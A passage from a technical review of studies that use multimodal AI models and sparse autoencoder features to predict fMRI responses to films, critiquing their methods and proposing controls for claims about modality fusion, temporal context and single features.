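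Oota and colleagues conclude that visual and language regions process information beyond what single-modality networks provide, and that TVLT has the more balanced representation of sight and sound. The first conclusion is plausible, but the extra information need not come from fusing the modalities. They removed one modality at a time, so the features left after removing video still included sound. ImageBind's features were also its picture and sound outputs concatenated, and a linear readout can only add the weighted contributions of each. ImageBind's advantage over single-modality networks could therefore arise without any interaction between modalities while the film plays.

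It is also uncertain whether the team removed all the visual information from ImageBind's features. To check, they correlated the original features with the version predicted from the video features, and took the low correlation of 0.56 as a sign that the removal had worked. But this correlation means that the video features accounted for only about 31% of the variance in ImageBind's features. The rest could include a great deal of visual information that the video networks represent differently or not at all. A better check would test whether a new regression, or a nonlinear one, could still recover the video features from the remainder.

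The small drops for TVLT have the same problem. They could mean that TVLT blends sight and sound so thoroughly that removing one has little effect. They could also mean that the single-modality networks, which were trained differently and sometimes received different amounts of context, could account for little of what TVLT represents. The sound networks received 16 seconds of audio at a time, whereas ImageBind and TVLT received 1.49 seconds.

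### Withholding an input from the model

Running the model without sound avoids the need for a second network. Zhang and colleagues did this with three of their seven omni models: Ming-flash-omni-2.0, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni. They masked one or two of the inputs, extracted new vectors, and fitted a new ridge regression each time. They fitted on seasons 1 to 5 of *Friends* and tested on season 6, using the average response of the four participants. They tried every combination except sound with subtitles. These are the prediction scores, averaged over 1,000 parcels:

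| Input to the model | Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.246 |
| Video | 0.317 | 0.311 | 0.299 |
| Sound | 0.331 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Video and subtitles | 0.348 | 0.330 | 0.338 |
| Video and sound | 0.379 | 0.352 | 0.357 |
| All three | 0.381 | 0.361 | 0.365 |

With sound alone, the model reaches 87% to 94% of the score it gets with video, sound and subtitles together. Adding subtitles to video raises the score by 0.019 to 0.039, but by only 0.002 to 0.009 if the model also has sound. Language may still matter when the gain is this small, because the soundtrack of a sitcom is mostly people talking, and an omni model can extract the words from it. The subtitles do contain useful information, but the model can apparently get most of it from the soundtrack.

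These averages could also hide local effects. An average gain of 0.009 across the cortex could be a gain of 0.09 in a tenth of the parcels and nothing elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the other inputs to video improved prediction mainly in the default mode network and in the control network, a group of frontal and parietal areas involved in directing attention and behaviour. Gains there suggest that sound and subtitles supplied information about the story as well as about the noises in the scene.

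Squaring the correlation scores gives a rough partition of the explained variance. For Ming-flash-omni-2.0, R² is about 0.100 for video, 0.110 for sound and 0.144 for the two together, so about 0.034 is unique to video, 0.043 is unique to sound and 0.066 is shared. The partition is rough because the square of an average correlation differs from the average of the squares. The regressions are also not truly nested, since vectors computed from video and sound together need not contain the vectors computed from either alone.

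Qwen3-Omni's results need a further caveat because the standard deviation of one unit's activity across tokens dominated its sound-only and subtitles-only features. At three of the four layers, those features behaved almost as if they had one dimension. This standard deviation accounted for 22% to 34% of the variance with other inputs, and for at most 1% in the other two models.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat Qwen3-Omni's 94% for sound as a lower bound, and any gain over its subtitles-only score as an upper bound. They had no version of the features without that number. The error may have been small, because 94% is the highest share among the three models.

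The team refitted the regression for every combination of inputs, so the sound-only score measures how well the model's response to sound can predict activity in the cortex. It does not measure how much the original regression, fitted with all the inputs, relied on sound. Measuring that reliance would require keeping the original weights and replacing only the features. The result could be quite different, because when picture and sound carry the same information, a regression with access to both can put most of its weight on either. The seven models' brain maps were also nearly identical, so the pattern in the table may depend more on *Friends* than on how any one model combines its inputs.

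### Comparing different models

Some studies compare a multimodal model with an unrelated single-modality one. This is the weakest way to identify a modality's contribution, because the two models usually differ in many other ways.

*Comprehensive Neural Representations of Naturalistic Stimuli through Multimodal Deep Learning* (Fu and colleagues) compared four sets of features on recordings of 178 people from the Human Connectome Project, who watched an hour of film. The features came from VALOR, a model trained to match video clips with text; CLIP, which matches still images with text; AlexNet, an older image network; and labels for objects and actions that people had assigned using the dictionary database WordNet. VALOR gave the best predictions across the whole brain, although AlexNet did better in early visual areas. The encoding models fitted to VALOR's features were also the best at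 predicting the average response of a different group of people to different films.

In the reviews that *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer called VALOR's advantage "somewhat expected", since CLIP and AlexNet process only still frames and the WordNet labels are coarse, and asked for a comparison with a pure video model. Another reviewer questioned what the result shows about the brain, because a richer description of a film should predict responses to it better in any case. A reviewer also noted that generalisation is usually tested on the same people watching new films, whereas the paper predicted other people's average response.

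Fu and colleagues accepted much of this. They now describe the second test as transfer across people and datasets and list the missing video model as a limitation. They attribute VALOR's advantage over CLIP to its training on clips several seconds long, which encourages it to represent whole events. That may be right, but they computed each VALOR vector from about one second of film, so the features could integrate information only over that short span.

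The study did not test Video Swin Transformer, the existing video network inside VALOR, on its own. That comparison matters for any claim about fusion, because if the network alone predicted the brain as well as VALOR did, the advantage would come from motion and not from language. The study also can't show how sight combines with sound, because its VALOR features came from matching video with text. Although VALOR stands for "Vision-Audio-Language Omni-peRception", the comparison did not test audio separately.

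*Instruction-Tuned Video-Audio Models Elucidate Functional Specialization in the Brain* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025), a second study by Oota's group, has a similar limitation. The team gave film clips to models trained to follow written instructions, such as "Caption the video in a short sentence". Six of the models accepted video and text, two accepted audio and text, and none accepted all three. The team used 13 instructions for video and 5 for audio, and took the features from the tokens of the models' answers.

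The video models scored about 15% higher than TVLT and about 20% higher than the single-modality networks. But they had 28 to 33 layers, compared with 12 in TVLT, and they generated sentences about the video. Size, training and describing the scene could each explain the difference. The team used variance partitioning to separate the effects of different instructions, not different modalities.

A high score in auditory cortex is not evidence that a model processes sound. In the study, the video models, which never received the soundtrack, predicted activity in auditory regions better than the audio models did. They seem unlikely to have learned anything about sound from silent clips. The test film was again *Life*, and the narration of a nature documentary usually describes what is on screen, so a written description of the picture would resemble the words that the participants were hearing.

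### Films unlike the training data

If a modality predicts brain activity only because of how picture, sound and dialogue go together in *Friends*, its contribution should change with films that combine them differently. Abdollahi, Mansouri Majoumerd and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain*, tested two encoders on both sets of films from the Algonauts competition. They took visual features from X-CLIP, a video-language model, and audio features from the speech recogniser Whisper. One encoder was linear, and the other used attention to combine the two modalities.

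| Encoder | *Friends*, season 7 | Six new films |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.212 | 0.105 |
| Attention-based | 0.218 | 0.098 |

The attention-based encoder did slightly better on the familiar sitcom, *Friends*, and slightly worse on the new films. Abdollahi and colleagues think it overfitted to the sitcom's style. Whatever it learned about combining sight and sound gave no advantage on the new films. This doesn't apply to every learned combination, since TRIBE used a transformer and won the competition on the same films.

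The paper's subtitle refers to "the dominance of audiovisual streams" because text features from the language model BERT did not significantly improve the predictions. That agrees with the tiny gain from subtitles in the omni models. But the team found this in preliminary tests and then dropped the text features, so neither encoder used them on the new films. The study shows that visual and audio features can predict responses to unfamiliar films, but the team did not test whether language would have helped. By contrast, Scotti and Tripathy concluded from the winning entries that features from all the modalities were essential.

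The fitting method may also explain why adding text did not improve prediction. Abdollahi and colleagues describe their linear encoder as minimising squared error, with no penalty on large weights. They supplied ten delayed copies of each feature, and they mention the risk of overfitting as a reason for leaving BERT out. Text might have improved prediction in a regression that penalised its weights separately.

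They suggest instead that text is redundant for native speakers, who can follow the story from the picture and sound. But the four participants were native or bilingual French speakers with advanced English comprehension, so the redundancy is harder to assume, though still possible.

The linear encoder's score also varied by film, with 0.137 on *Pulp Fiction* and only 0.058 on the silent Chaplin film. In auditory cortex it scored highest on the documentary *Planet Earth*, where the narration describes the pictures. Abdollahi and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to matching sound and pictures. A simpler possibility is that when two modalities carry the same information, the encoder can average two noisy versions of it, which would raise the score without any interaction between the modalities.

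### Which fusion claims could fail

A model with separate encoders for sight and sound can still predict brain activity well, which casts doubt on the claim that a model must process the two together to predict areas that respond to both. In the comparison by Oota and colleagues, ImageBind, which has separate encoders, did about as well across the whole brain as TVLT, which processes sight and sound together. ImageBind did better in the angular gyrus, and TVLT did better in part of the medial prefrontal cortex. The two models differ in too many ways to show which design is better.

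For *Friends*, and for the cortex as a whole, the results of Zhang and colleagues also count against the claim that an omni model gains a lot from receiving dialogue as text when it already receives the audio. The model could still be using language, because the soundtrack contains the dialogue.

The more interesting claim is that a model combines sight and sound in roughly the way the cortex does. This claim would be hard to defend if vectors from joint runs never predicted brain responses better than concatenated vectors from separate runs, even in areas that other experiments have shown to combine the two. But that result might only reflect noise unless researchers first showed that their method could detect an interaction of realistic size, for example by adding an artificial one to the recordings.

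The layer at which the joint run's advantage first appears provides a further check. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that audio and video tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni exchange information in the early to middle layers. Before that exchange, a joint run should give nearly the same vectors as two separate runs, so it should predict the brain no better. If the joint vectors already predicted better at the first layer, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as the model's odd behaviour when an input is missing. If they predicted better only after the exchange, the brain data would support the claim about where the model combines its inputs.

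These results can't contradict a claim about which modality determines the model's answers, because the prediction score doesn't depend on whether the model uses the information.

Withholding inputs would show whether the dialogue, the picture or the music activates the failing-plan feature in the model. To attribute the feature's prediction of brain activity to one of them, researchers would also need to scan people watching versions of the scene in which the three don't change together. In one version, for example, the forger's buyer might wait until a later shot to say that he is a policeman.

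## Comparing the time spans used by the model and by the cortex

The failing-plan claim includes a duration of about 20 seconds. Developers might claim more broadly that a model integrates story context over tens of seconds. To check such a claim against the brain, researchers cut a film into clips of one length, run the model on every clip and fit an encoding model that predicts fMRI responses from the resulting vectors. They repeat this with other lengths and record which length gives the best predictions for each brain area. If the claim is right, long clips should work best for areas with long temporal receptive windows.

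A model integrates information over time if earlier events change how it represents later ones. In the burglary example, it would represent the empty safe differently because of the phone call 20 seconds earlier. Better predictions from longer clips are not enough to show this, because a model that only averaged everything in the clip would also keep some trace of the call, and that trace alone might make its features better at predicting a slow brain area.

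The method comes from research on language. Jain and Huth (2018) used the vectors of a recurrent language model to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and varied how many preceding words the model received. They also gave it distorted context, and concluded that their improvement over older methods came partly from context and partly from better representations of single words. Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) found that large language models predicted listeners' brain activity best with only a few dozen words of context. Adding a running summary of the earlier story improved prediction in brain areas that integrate information over long periods. A longer input may therefore match the cortex poorly if the model doesn't condense it.

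### The clip-length study

A third study by Oota's group, *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to films. It used clips of 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 seconds, with a new clip starting every 1.49 seconds. The group trained and tested encoding models on the same CNeuroMod films as in its comparison of ImageBind and TVLT. It used data from four participants and averaged each participant's responses across two viewings of the test film, *Life*.

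The study compared Qwen2.5-Omni and DATE, an adaptation of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to long videos, with two video-only networks, TimeSformer and VideoMAE. The two larger models received each clip with one of four instructions, which asked them to explain a character's motivation, say whether the moment was an event boundary, describe how it might connect to the broader story, or give a summary. The features were the vectors of the tokens each model generated in reply, averaged at each layer. The video-only networks received no instruction.

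As clips grew from 3 to 24 seconds, the normalised score rose from 0.67 to 0.943 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.67 to 0.894 for DATE, but only from 0.58 to 0.621 for the video-only networks. The difference between Qwen2.5-Omni and the video-only networks was not significant with 3-second clips (p = 0.107) but was significant at every longer length.

The team calculated the normalised score of 0.943 by dividing each voxel's correlation by an estimate of how well other participants' recordings could predict that voxel, and averaging the results. The estimate was at most about 0.4, and the average included voxels where it was as low as 0.05. Where the estimate is 0.05, a correlation of 0.06 gives a score of 1.2. A score near 1 therefore doesn't mean that the predictions were nearly perfect. For comparison, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues reached an unnormalised correlation of 0.168 on *Life*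 with Qwen2.5-Omni features alone, although they predicted parcels and used a different encoder.

The best clip length varied across the cortex. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it was about 6 seconds in the posterior temporal lobe, 12 seconds in the anterior temporal lobe and middle frontal gyrus, and 18 to 24 seconds in the angular gyrus, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex. These lengths broadly agree with the time windows researchers measured by scrambling films and stories. The agreement is less convincing within the language system, because the study that located each person's language regions separately found no detectable difference between those regions' time windows.

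The map shows only the best clip length for each voxel, so a voxel that scored 0.300 with 9-second clips and 0.301 with 12-second clips would count only towards 12. Oota and colleagues note that 9-second clips were often competitive but rarely scored highest. The best length was also not very stable. Many voxels in the angular gyrus did best with 6 seconds, and the paper gives two accounts of DATE, one in which 12 seconds was most often the best length in most regions and another in which 18 to 24 seconds was. Researchers could choose the best length for each voxel on one film and check whether it is still the best on another. They would also need longer clips, since a voxel that does best with 24 seconds might do even better with 40.

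The choice of test film matters more for a claim about stories. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues describe *Life* as a nature documentary "without human characters or storylines", so the study barely tests whether a model follows a plot, though a viewer might still need the previous 20 seconds to know which animal is hunting which.

### More frames

Longer clips also contained more frames, so the team repeated the analysis for Qwen2.5-Omni at one frame per second. For the 3-second clips, they used four frames, the model's minimum.

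| Clip length | Frames, default | Score, default | Frames, one per second | Score, one per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 9 | 0.667 | 4 | 0.636 |
| 6 s | 9 | 0.732 | 6 | 0.692 |
| 9 s | 12 | 0.785 | 9 | 0.752 |
| 12 s | 16 | 0.843 | 12 | 0.818 |
| 18 s | 24 | 0.894 | 18 | 0.957 |
| 24 s | 30 | 0.890 | 24 | 0.943 |

Oota and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the length of the clip, not the number of frames, but at one frame per second, longer clips also have more frames. Combining the two sets of results allows a fairer comparison. With nine frames, the score rose from 0.667 at 3 seconds to 0.732 at 6 seconds and 0.752 at 9 seconds, so a longer span helped without any extra frames. Extra frames also helped at 9 seconds, where going from 9 to 12 raised the score from 0.752 to 0.785.

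The results for the longest clips are harder to interpret. The headline score of 0.943 is listed under one frame per second, not the default method. Sampling one frame per second also gives the lower score for clips of up to 12 seconds and the higher score for longer clips. A simple explanation would be that the two columns of scores are swapped in the last two rows. With 24 frames, the score as printed rises from 0.894 at 18 seconds to 0.943 at 24 seconds, but if the columns are swapped, it falls from 0.957 to 0.890. Either way, the gain from 3 to 24 seconds is at least a third, but it is unclear whether extending clips beyond 18 seconds helped.

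### The instruction and the sound

Removing the instruction lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 0.069 with 3-second clips and by 0.226 with 18-second clips. Subtracting these drops from the table's scores gives about 0.60 at 3 seconds and either 0.67 or 0.73 at 18 seconds, depending on which column is right. The gain from longer clips would be 0.07 or 0.13 without an instruction, compared with 0.23 or 0.29 with one. More than half of the benefit of longer clips therefore seems to depend on asking the model a question about them.

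This favours an explanation based on text. A model has more to describe in a 24-second clip than in a 3-second one, and the features come from the words it generates. Those words may also resemble the narration of *Life*, as in the group's study of instruction-tuned models. To write a good description, the model would have to understand the clip, but not necessarily relate its end to its beginning.

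The instruction also changed which scenes the encoding model linked to an area. For each area, the team picked the ten clips with the strongest predicted response. When the instruction changed, an area that responds to objects kept roughly six of its ten clips, while the angular gyrus kept fewer than one on average. Oota and colleagues interpret this as a sign that instructions bring out different aspects of what higher areas represent. But the participants received no instructions, so a list that changes almost completely with the wording of a task is weak evidence about what the angular gyrus responds to.

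Sound contributed less. Removing it lowered the score by 0.056 at 3 seconds and 0.129 at 24 seconds, so about a quarter to a third of the gain from longer clips depended on it. The paper attributes the benefit of longer clips to models that process video and sound together, but DATE improved by a third even though the model it adapts processes only pictures and text.

The video-only networks are a poor comparison for isolating the effect of context, because they also differ from the larger models in size, training and access to language. In their standard forms they take only 8 or 16 frames, so the frames are farther apart in a longer clip. Their small gain therefore doesn't show that video is insufficient without sound or text.

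### Smoother features

Neighbouring 3-second clips share half of their material, while neighbouring 24-second clips share 94%. Features from longer clips therefore change more slowly, and they may be better at predicting activity in brain areas that also change slowly, whether or not the model uses the context.

A simple case shows how far this could go. Suppose some property of a film, such as how much animals are moving, varies randomly from moment to moment. A model reports its average over a clip of W seconds, and a brain area responds to its average over the last V seconds. The correlation between the two is

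r = √(min(W, V) / max(W, V))

| Clip length | Area that averages 5 seconds | Area that averages 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 6 s | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 12 s | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 18 s | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 24 s | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The short clip matches the fast area better and the long clip matches the slow one better, even though neither the model nor the brain area relates one event to another. Adding delayed copies of the features to the regression reduces this effect but can't remove it. Five copies of a 3-second feature together cover about 9 seconds, which raises the correlation with the slow area from 0.39 to about 0.67, but 9 seconds is still less than half of the slow area's 20 seconds.

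Some evidence suggests that smoothing does not explain the whole result. The video-only networks were given clips that overlapped just as much, yet their average score rose by only 7%. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found that widening their learned temporal filter from 13 to 67 seconds raised the score on *Life* from 0.177 to 0.192, or about 8%. This gain is much smaller than the one in the clip-length study, though the two encoders differ.

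Other evidence supports the smoothing explanation. Oota and colleagues appear to describe the same gradient in their maps for the video-only networks, where longer clips better predict activity in association areas and shorter clips better predict it in early sensory areas. If networks that gain so little from longer clips still show the gradient, it is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni integrates a story.

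Researchers can avoid much of the problem by changing which vectors they average. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 20 seconds of film but averaged only the vectors of the tokens from the current fMRI image, so earlier film could influence the features only through attention. If longer context still raised the score with this method, that would be better evidence that the model uses its past input. It wouldn't show how the model uses that input, because attention can compute a plain average.

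### Controls that separate the explanations

The most useful control is to average the features from short clips over the same span as the long ones. Fifteen successive, overlapping 3-second clips span 24 seconds. Their average changes about as slowly as the feature from a single 24-second clip, but the model never processes more than 3 seconds at once. If averaged short clips predict a long-window area as well as real long clips do, the result can be explained without supposing that the model integrates information over the longer span. *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (2026) uses similar averages for another purpose, predicting children's responses to a spoken story from a language model's current vector together with its averages over the last 1.5 and 4.5 seconds.

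Researchers can also keep the last 3 seconds of a 24-second clip and shuffle the 21 seconds before them, so that the clip has the same frames and events but no longer in a sensible order. To keep neighbouring clips similar, they should give each short piece of film a fixed random rank and order the pieces in each shuffled section by rank. Shuffling every clip independently would make neighbouring clips differ more than before, and the features would become less smooth.

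Another option is to replace the first 21 seconds with film from a different scene. The substitute should also move forward steadily, for example by always coming from ten minutes earlier in the film. Its characters and lighting should resemble those of the real scene, so that the model can't benefit merely from identifying the film. In both tests, the features should come only from tokens in the last 3 seconds. Otherwise, the score might fall just because the average includes vectors for irrelevant film.

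The table shows how each altered version should score in a long-window area, compared with an intact 24-second clip.

| What longer clips provide | Averaged 3-second clips | Earlier film shuffled | Earlier film from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| More input, whatever it contains | Lower | Same | Same |
| A running average of moments | Same | Same | Lower |
| Earlier events that change how the model represents the present | Lower | Same | Lower |
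| The order of those events | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Only the last two rows would support a claim of integration. In the burglary example, averaged short clips would contain the phone call and the empty safe as separate events. A feature for a failing plan might need both at once, and it should disappear if the earlier footage is replaced with footage from a scene without the call. As found earlier, shuffling frames barely affects many models' performance on common benchmarks, so the third row is a real possibility.

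An abrupt cut could also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the story. Early visual areas can help check for this, because their time windows are too short for the earlier film to matter. If the model's features from the altered clips also predict these areas less accurately, the drop in long-window areas probably has little to do with the story.

*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, has a setting that lets the context grow to a maximum length and then restarts it from nothing. The model therefore has almost no context just after a restart and the full amount just before the next one. Researchers could compare how well the encoding model predicts fMRI responses at these two kinds of moment, which takes less computation than running the model on thousands of overlapping clips. The library also includes a baseline whose features depend only on how close two moments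 are in time. Features from long clips should at least predict the responses better than this baseline.

### Layer order without time

Using 12-second clips, Oota and colleagues found that the first layers of Qwen2.5-Omni best predicted early visual and auditory cortex. Middle to late layers best predicted areas that respond to objects and scenes, and the deepest layers best predicted the inferior frontal gyrus and anterior temporal lobe. Areas further from the senses tend to have longer time windows, so this pattern might seem to be separate evidence that deeper layers integrate over longer periods.

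DINOv3 shows a similar order, even though it processes one still image at a time and so has no earlier frames to integrate. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. For each location in the cortex, the study identified which of 22 layers best predicted the response. The depth of that layer correlated at 0.38 with the location's distance from the primary visual cortex.

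They also trained the model from scratch and measured how much training it needed to reach half its final prediction score for each area. Areas with slower intrinsic timescales needed more training, with a correlation of 0.71. A link between a model and the brain's timescales can therefore arise without any processing over time, perhaps because slow areas represent more abstract things that are harder to learn. The order of layers depended on training. Early in training it was reversed, and the deepest layers were best at predicting low-level responses.

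A better test would vary both layer depth and clip length, because the layer order for 12-second clips alone can't show whether deeper layers integrate over longer periods. If they do, lengthening the clip from 3 to 24 seconds should improve predictions in long-window areas more for deeper layers than for early ones.

### Why two studies disagree about the last layer

In the clip-length study, the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni gave the best predictions when averaged over the cortex. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues fitted separate encoding models at four depths of seven omni models, six predicted best at the halfway point and one at a quarter of the way through. The two studies probably used the same network, because the clip-length study describes a Qwen2.5-Omni with 36 layers, which matches the 3-billion-parameter version that Zhang and colleagues tested. They report scores for that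 version of 0.3164, 0.3322, 0.3286 and 0.3171 from the shallowest depth to the deepest.

| | Oota and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One of four questions about the clip | None reported |
| Vectors averaged over | The tokens of the model's answer | The film tokens for one fMRI image |
| Input | Video and sound | Video, sound and subtitles |
| Delay | Five delays | One fixed lag of two images |
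| Brain responses | Voxels of each participant | Parcels averaged over participants |
| Test film | *Life* | *Friends*, season 6 |

The choice of tokens is the most likely cause. The last layer prepares the model's next word. While the model answers a question about a clip, that word is usually part of a description of the scene, so the last layer's vectors should contain a lot of information about the scene's meaning. The model has no word to produce at a token for a patch of video, and training does little to preserve a rich description of the patch in the last layer.

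The other differences could also contribute. Much of *Life* is narrated, which may favour layers close to the model's verbal output. Zhang and colleagues also considered whether the drop occurs because reducing every layer to 512 numbers loses more information from the last one. They argue that this would produce a steady decline with depth, whereas Ming-flash-omni-2.0's score fell mainly in the last quarter. The drop is also small. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the last layer scored 4.5% below the best of the four depths tested, and the true peak could lie between them.

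To separate these explanations, researchers could run the 36-layer model on *Life* with and without an instruction, save the vectors of both the film tokens and the answer tokens, and use the same regression throughout. If the choice of tokens is responsible, the last layer should do best only for answer tokens. If it also does best for film tokens without an instruction, the film or the regression is the more likely cause.

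## Testing single features by removing them

The failing-plan claim concerns one feature, but most encoding models of film watching use the activity of whole layers. A layer can predict a long-window area well without containing any feature for failing plans. To test particular features, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to break the video model's activity into features, fit the encoding model to them, and remove some. The encoding model relied on the removed features if its prediction score falls, and the video model relied on them if its answers get worse.

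### Sparse features as regressors

In the common TopK version of a sparse autoencoder, these formulas give the feature activities z for a model's vector h, and the rebuilt vector ĥ:

z = TopK(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The autoencoder learns the weights W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d during training. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and five features have values of 2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.5 and 0.9, only 2.1 and 1.4 remain. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in the model's activity. The rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value, plus the offset b_d.

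For an encoding model, researchers average z over all the tokens within one fMRI image and use this average, z̄, in place of the model's own vector. Zhang and colleagues did this for two omni models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-flash-omni-2.0, with a tool they call Brain-Scope. The readout is a ridge regression that predicts the response of 1,000 parcels two images later:

ŷ(t + 2) = R z̄(t) + b_R

R has one weight for each pair of parcel and feature. The team also trained an autoencoder for a third model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, but the readout there uses the model's own averaged vector instead of z̄. The autoencoders had 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which 32 were active for each token. The averages are less sparse because one fMRI image covers many tokens, so an average over 100 tokens could have up to 3,200 active features.

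Sparse features should predict brain activity about as well as the original vectors do. If a regression on the original vector h has weights b, and h is roughly W_d z + b_d, then the prediction b · h is roughly a constant plus the sum of z_j (b · w_j) over all features j, where w_j is feature j's direction. Any linear readout of the vector is therefore also a linear readout of the features, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A good score shows that the autoencoder preserved the relevant information, but not that its features are the units in which the model or the brain represents a film.

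### Results from language

The most detailed results come from people listening to sentences and stories, not watching films. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used brain recordings from eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. The features came from an autoencoder with about 32,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each voxel, they selected features with lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, then fitted a ridge regression on those features and surprisal, a measure of how improbable the sentence's words are under the language model.

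Lasso selected about 18 features per voxel on average, and these predicted responses nearly as well as the model's original vectors of 2,304 numbers. The features also recovered tuning that earlier research had found. In voxels that respond to hard-to-process sentences, surprisal alone predicted as well as surprisal and features together. In voxels that respond to abstract sentences, lasso gave a scenery feature a negative weight in 156 of 160 cases and an emotion feature a positive weight in 144. This agreement with earlier research is good evidence for the method, because the autoencoder learned its features without any brain data.

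Lepori and colleagues then looked at voxels whose tuning was unknown. They found a cluster of 32 that responded to sentences about people, with features for relationships, pronouns and people's actions. Next they searched 1,490 other voxels for the same profile of ten features, regardless of their location in the brain. Five of the eight participants had more than three matching voxels. In those five, 80% of the matching voxels were in the part of the left temporoparietal junction that other studies link to reasoning about people's thoughts. Among voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs, 23% were there. The location is more convincing than a high prediction score because the researchers didn't use it to choose the voxels.

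A feature's label may not explain why the feature predicts brain activity. One feature that lasso selected especially often was active only on the first token of a sentence, so its average over the sentence was higher when the sentence had fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the average mainly reflected how many rare words the tokenizer had split into pieces. The same could happen with films. If a feature is active on one token per fMRI image, its average falls as the subtitles add tokens, so it could predict activity in language areas just by tracking how much people are talking.

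Specific features also seem less useful than general ones for predicting voxels. The autoencoder's training ordered the features from general to specific, and lasso tended to select the first 128, which were 0.4% of the total. A feature as specific as one for a failing plan might add little to the prediction even if its label is right. However, the experiment could have favoured general features. The team checked that specific features were active during the sentences, but if a feature is active in only a handful of the 200 sentences, a regression has little data for estimating its weight.

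Lepori and colleagues mention concurrent language research by Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), who used sparse features to distinguish time windows and broad cortical regions in recordings made inside the skull. These recordings avoid the delay of the BOLD signal, so the approach is promising for testing claims about how long a feature lasts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared different kinds of features using recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 labelled the features as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related or other, and two people checked a sample. In layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, the prediction score was 0.304 with all features, 0.285 with only semantic features, and 0.198 with an equal number of randomly chosen features. Meaning clearly matters, but the random features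 still reached about two thirds of the full score.

In their best test, Guo and colleagues used three earlier research programmes to specify in advance which of five brain regions each of five semantic categories should predict. They selected 10 of the 25 possible combinations. Seven combinations were significant, and six of those were among the 10 selected. An overlap this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. None of the significant combinations they list involves event structure, the category closest to a failing plan.

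They also removed the semantic features by replacing their activity with its average. They report that the squared correlation fell by 0.14, compared with 0.06 for random features with the same total variance. But the full encoding model explained only 0.092 of the variance, and a squared correlation can't fall by more than its starting value, so the 0.14 and the 0.092 presumably come from different voxels or different measures. The result of refitting the regression without the semantic features is easier to interpret. The correlation was then 0.194, so the explained variance fell from 0.092 to about 0.038. This is a large drop in the prediction of brain activity, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL needed the semantic features to predict words.

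### Matching features to voxels in vision

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched single features to voxels without using regression. They trained autoencoders on every layer of six vision models and used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. For each voxel, they found the feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's response. The similarity reached 0.76 in the best voxel but averaged only 0.24. Features matched to areas that respond to faces, bodies, places, words or food were usually most active for pictures of those things.

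This method makes it easy to see which feature matches which voxel, but with so many candidates, some can match by chance. A typical vision model in the study has 12 layers of 768 numbers, and the autoencoders had 16 times as many features as numbers, or about 147,000 in total. If all of these features were unrelated to a voxel and to each other, the best would still correlate with the voxel at about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs. The similarities that Mao and colleagues found are well above that. But an hour of film might contain only about 500 effectively independent moments, and the best of 147,000 unrelated features would then correlate at about 0.2. A film study would therefore have to choose the feature using one film and measure its similarity on another.

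In *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through FMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025), Ren, Wang and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 184 people watching films, from the Human Connectome Project. They studied units inside the attention layers of CLIP and of METER, a model that mixes information from pictures and text. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying a query vector from one with a key vector from the other, dimension by dimension, and adding up the products. Each unit corresponds to one dimension, and its activity is the average product over all pairs of tokens. They report that CLIP's separate branches for pictures and text were more specialised by modality, while METER's activity was more unified.

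The average over all pairs equals the average query value times the average key value, so it contains no information about which token attended to which, even though attention determines this. Ren and colleagues also condensed the thousands of units into 128 patterns over time before predicting the recordings. A voxel that follows one of these patterns can't be assigned to a single unit, so the method suits claims about whole architectures better than claims about individual features.

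### Removing features from omni models

Brain-Scope is the closest existing test to the one required to check the failing-plan claim. Zhang and colleagues first measured the correlation between each sparse feature's activity and the average fMRI response of each of seven large brain networks. They took the 24 features with the highest correlation for each network and removed duplicates, which left 98 brain-predicting features in Qwen3-Omni, 115 in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 111 in Ming-flash-omni-2.0. For each model, they also picked an equal number of control features. The controls had middling correlations with the brain and, as far as possible, were active as often and as strongly as the brain-predicting features.

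The team then set one group or the other to zero and let the model continue. Setting feature j to zero subtracts its contribution from the vector of every token:

h′ = h − z_j w_j

They measured how much the prediction score fell and, separately, how many multiple-choice questions the model still answered correctly. The questions came from five public benchmarks unrelated to the brain recordings. The table shows how much more damage removing the brain-predicting features did than removing the controls.

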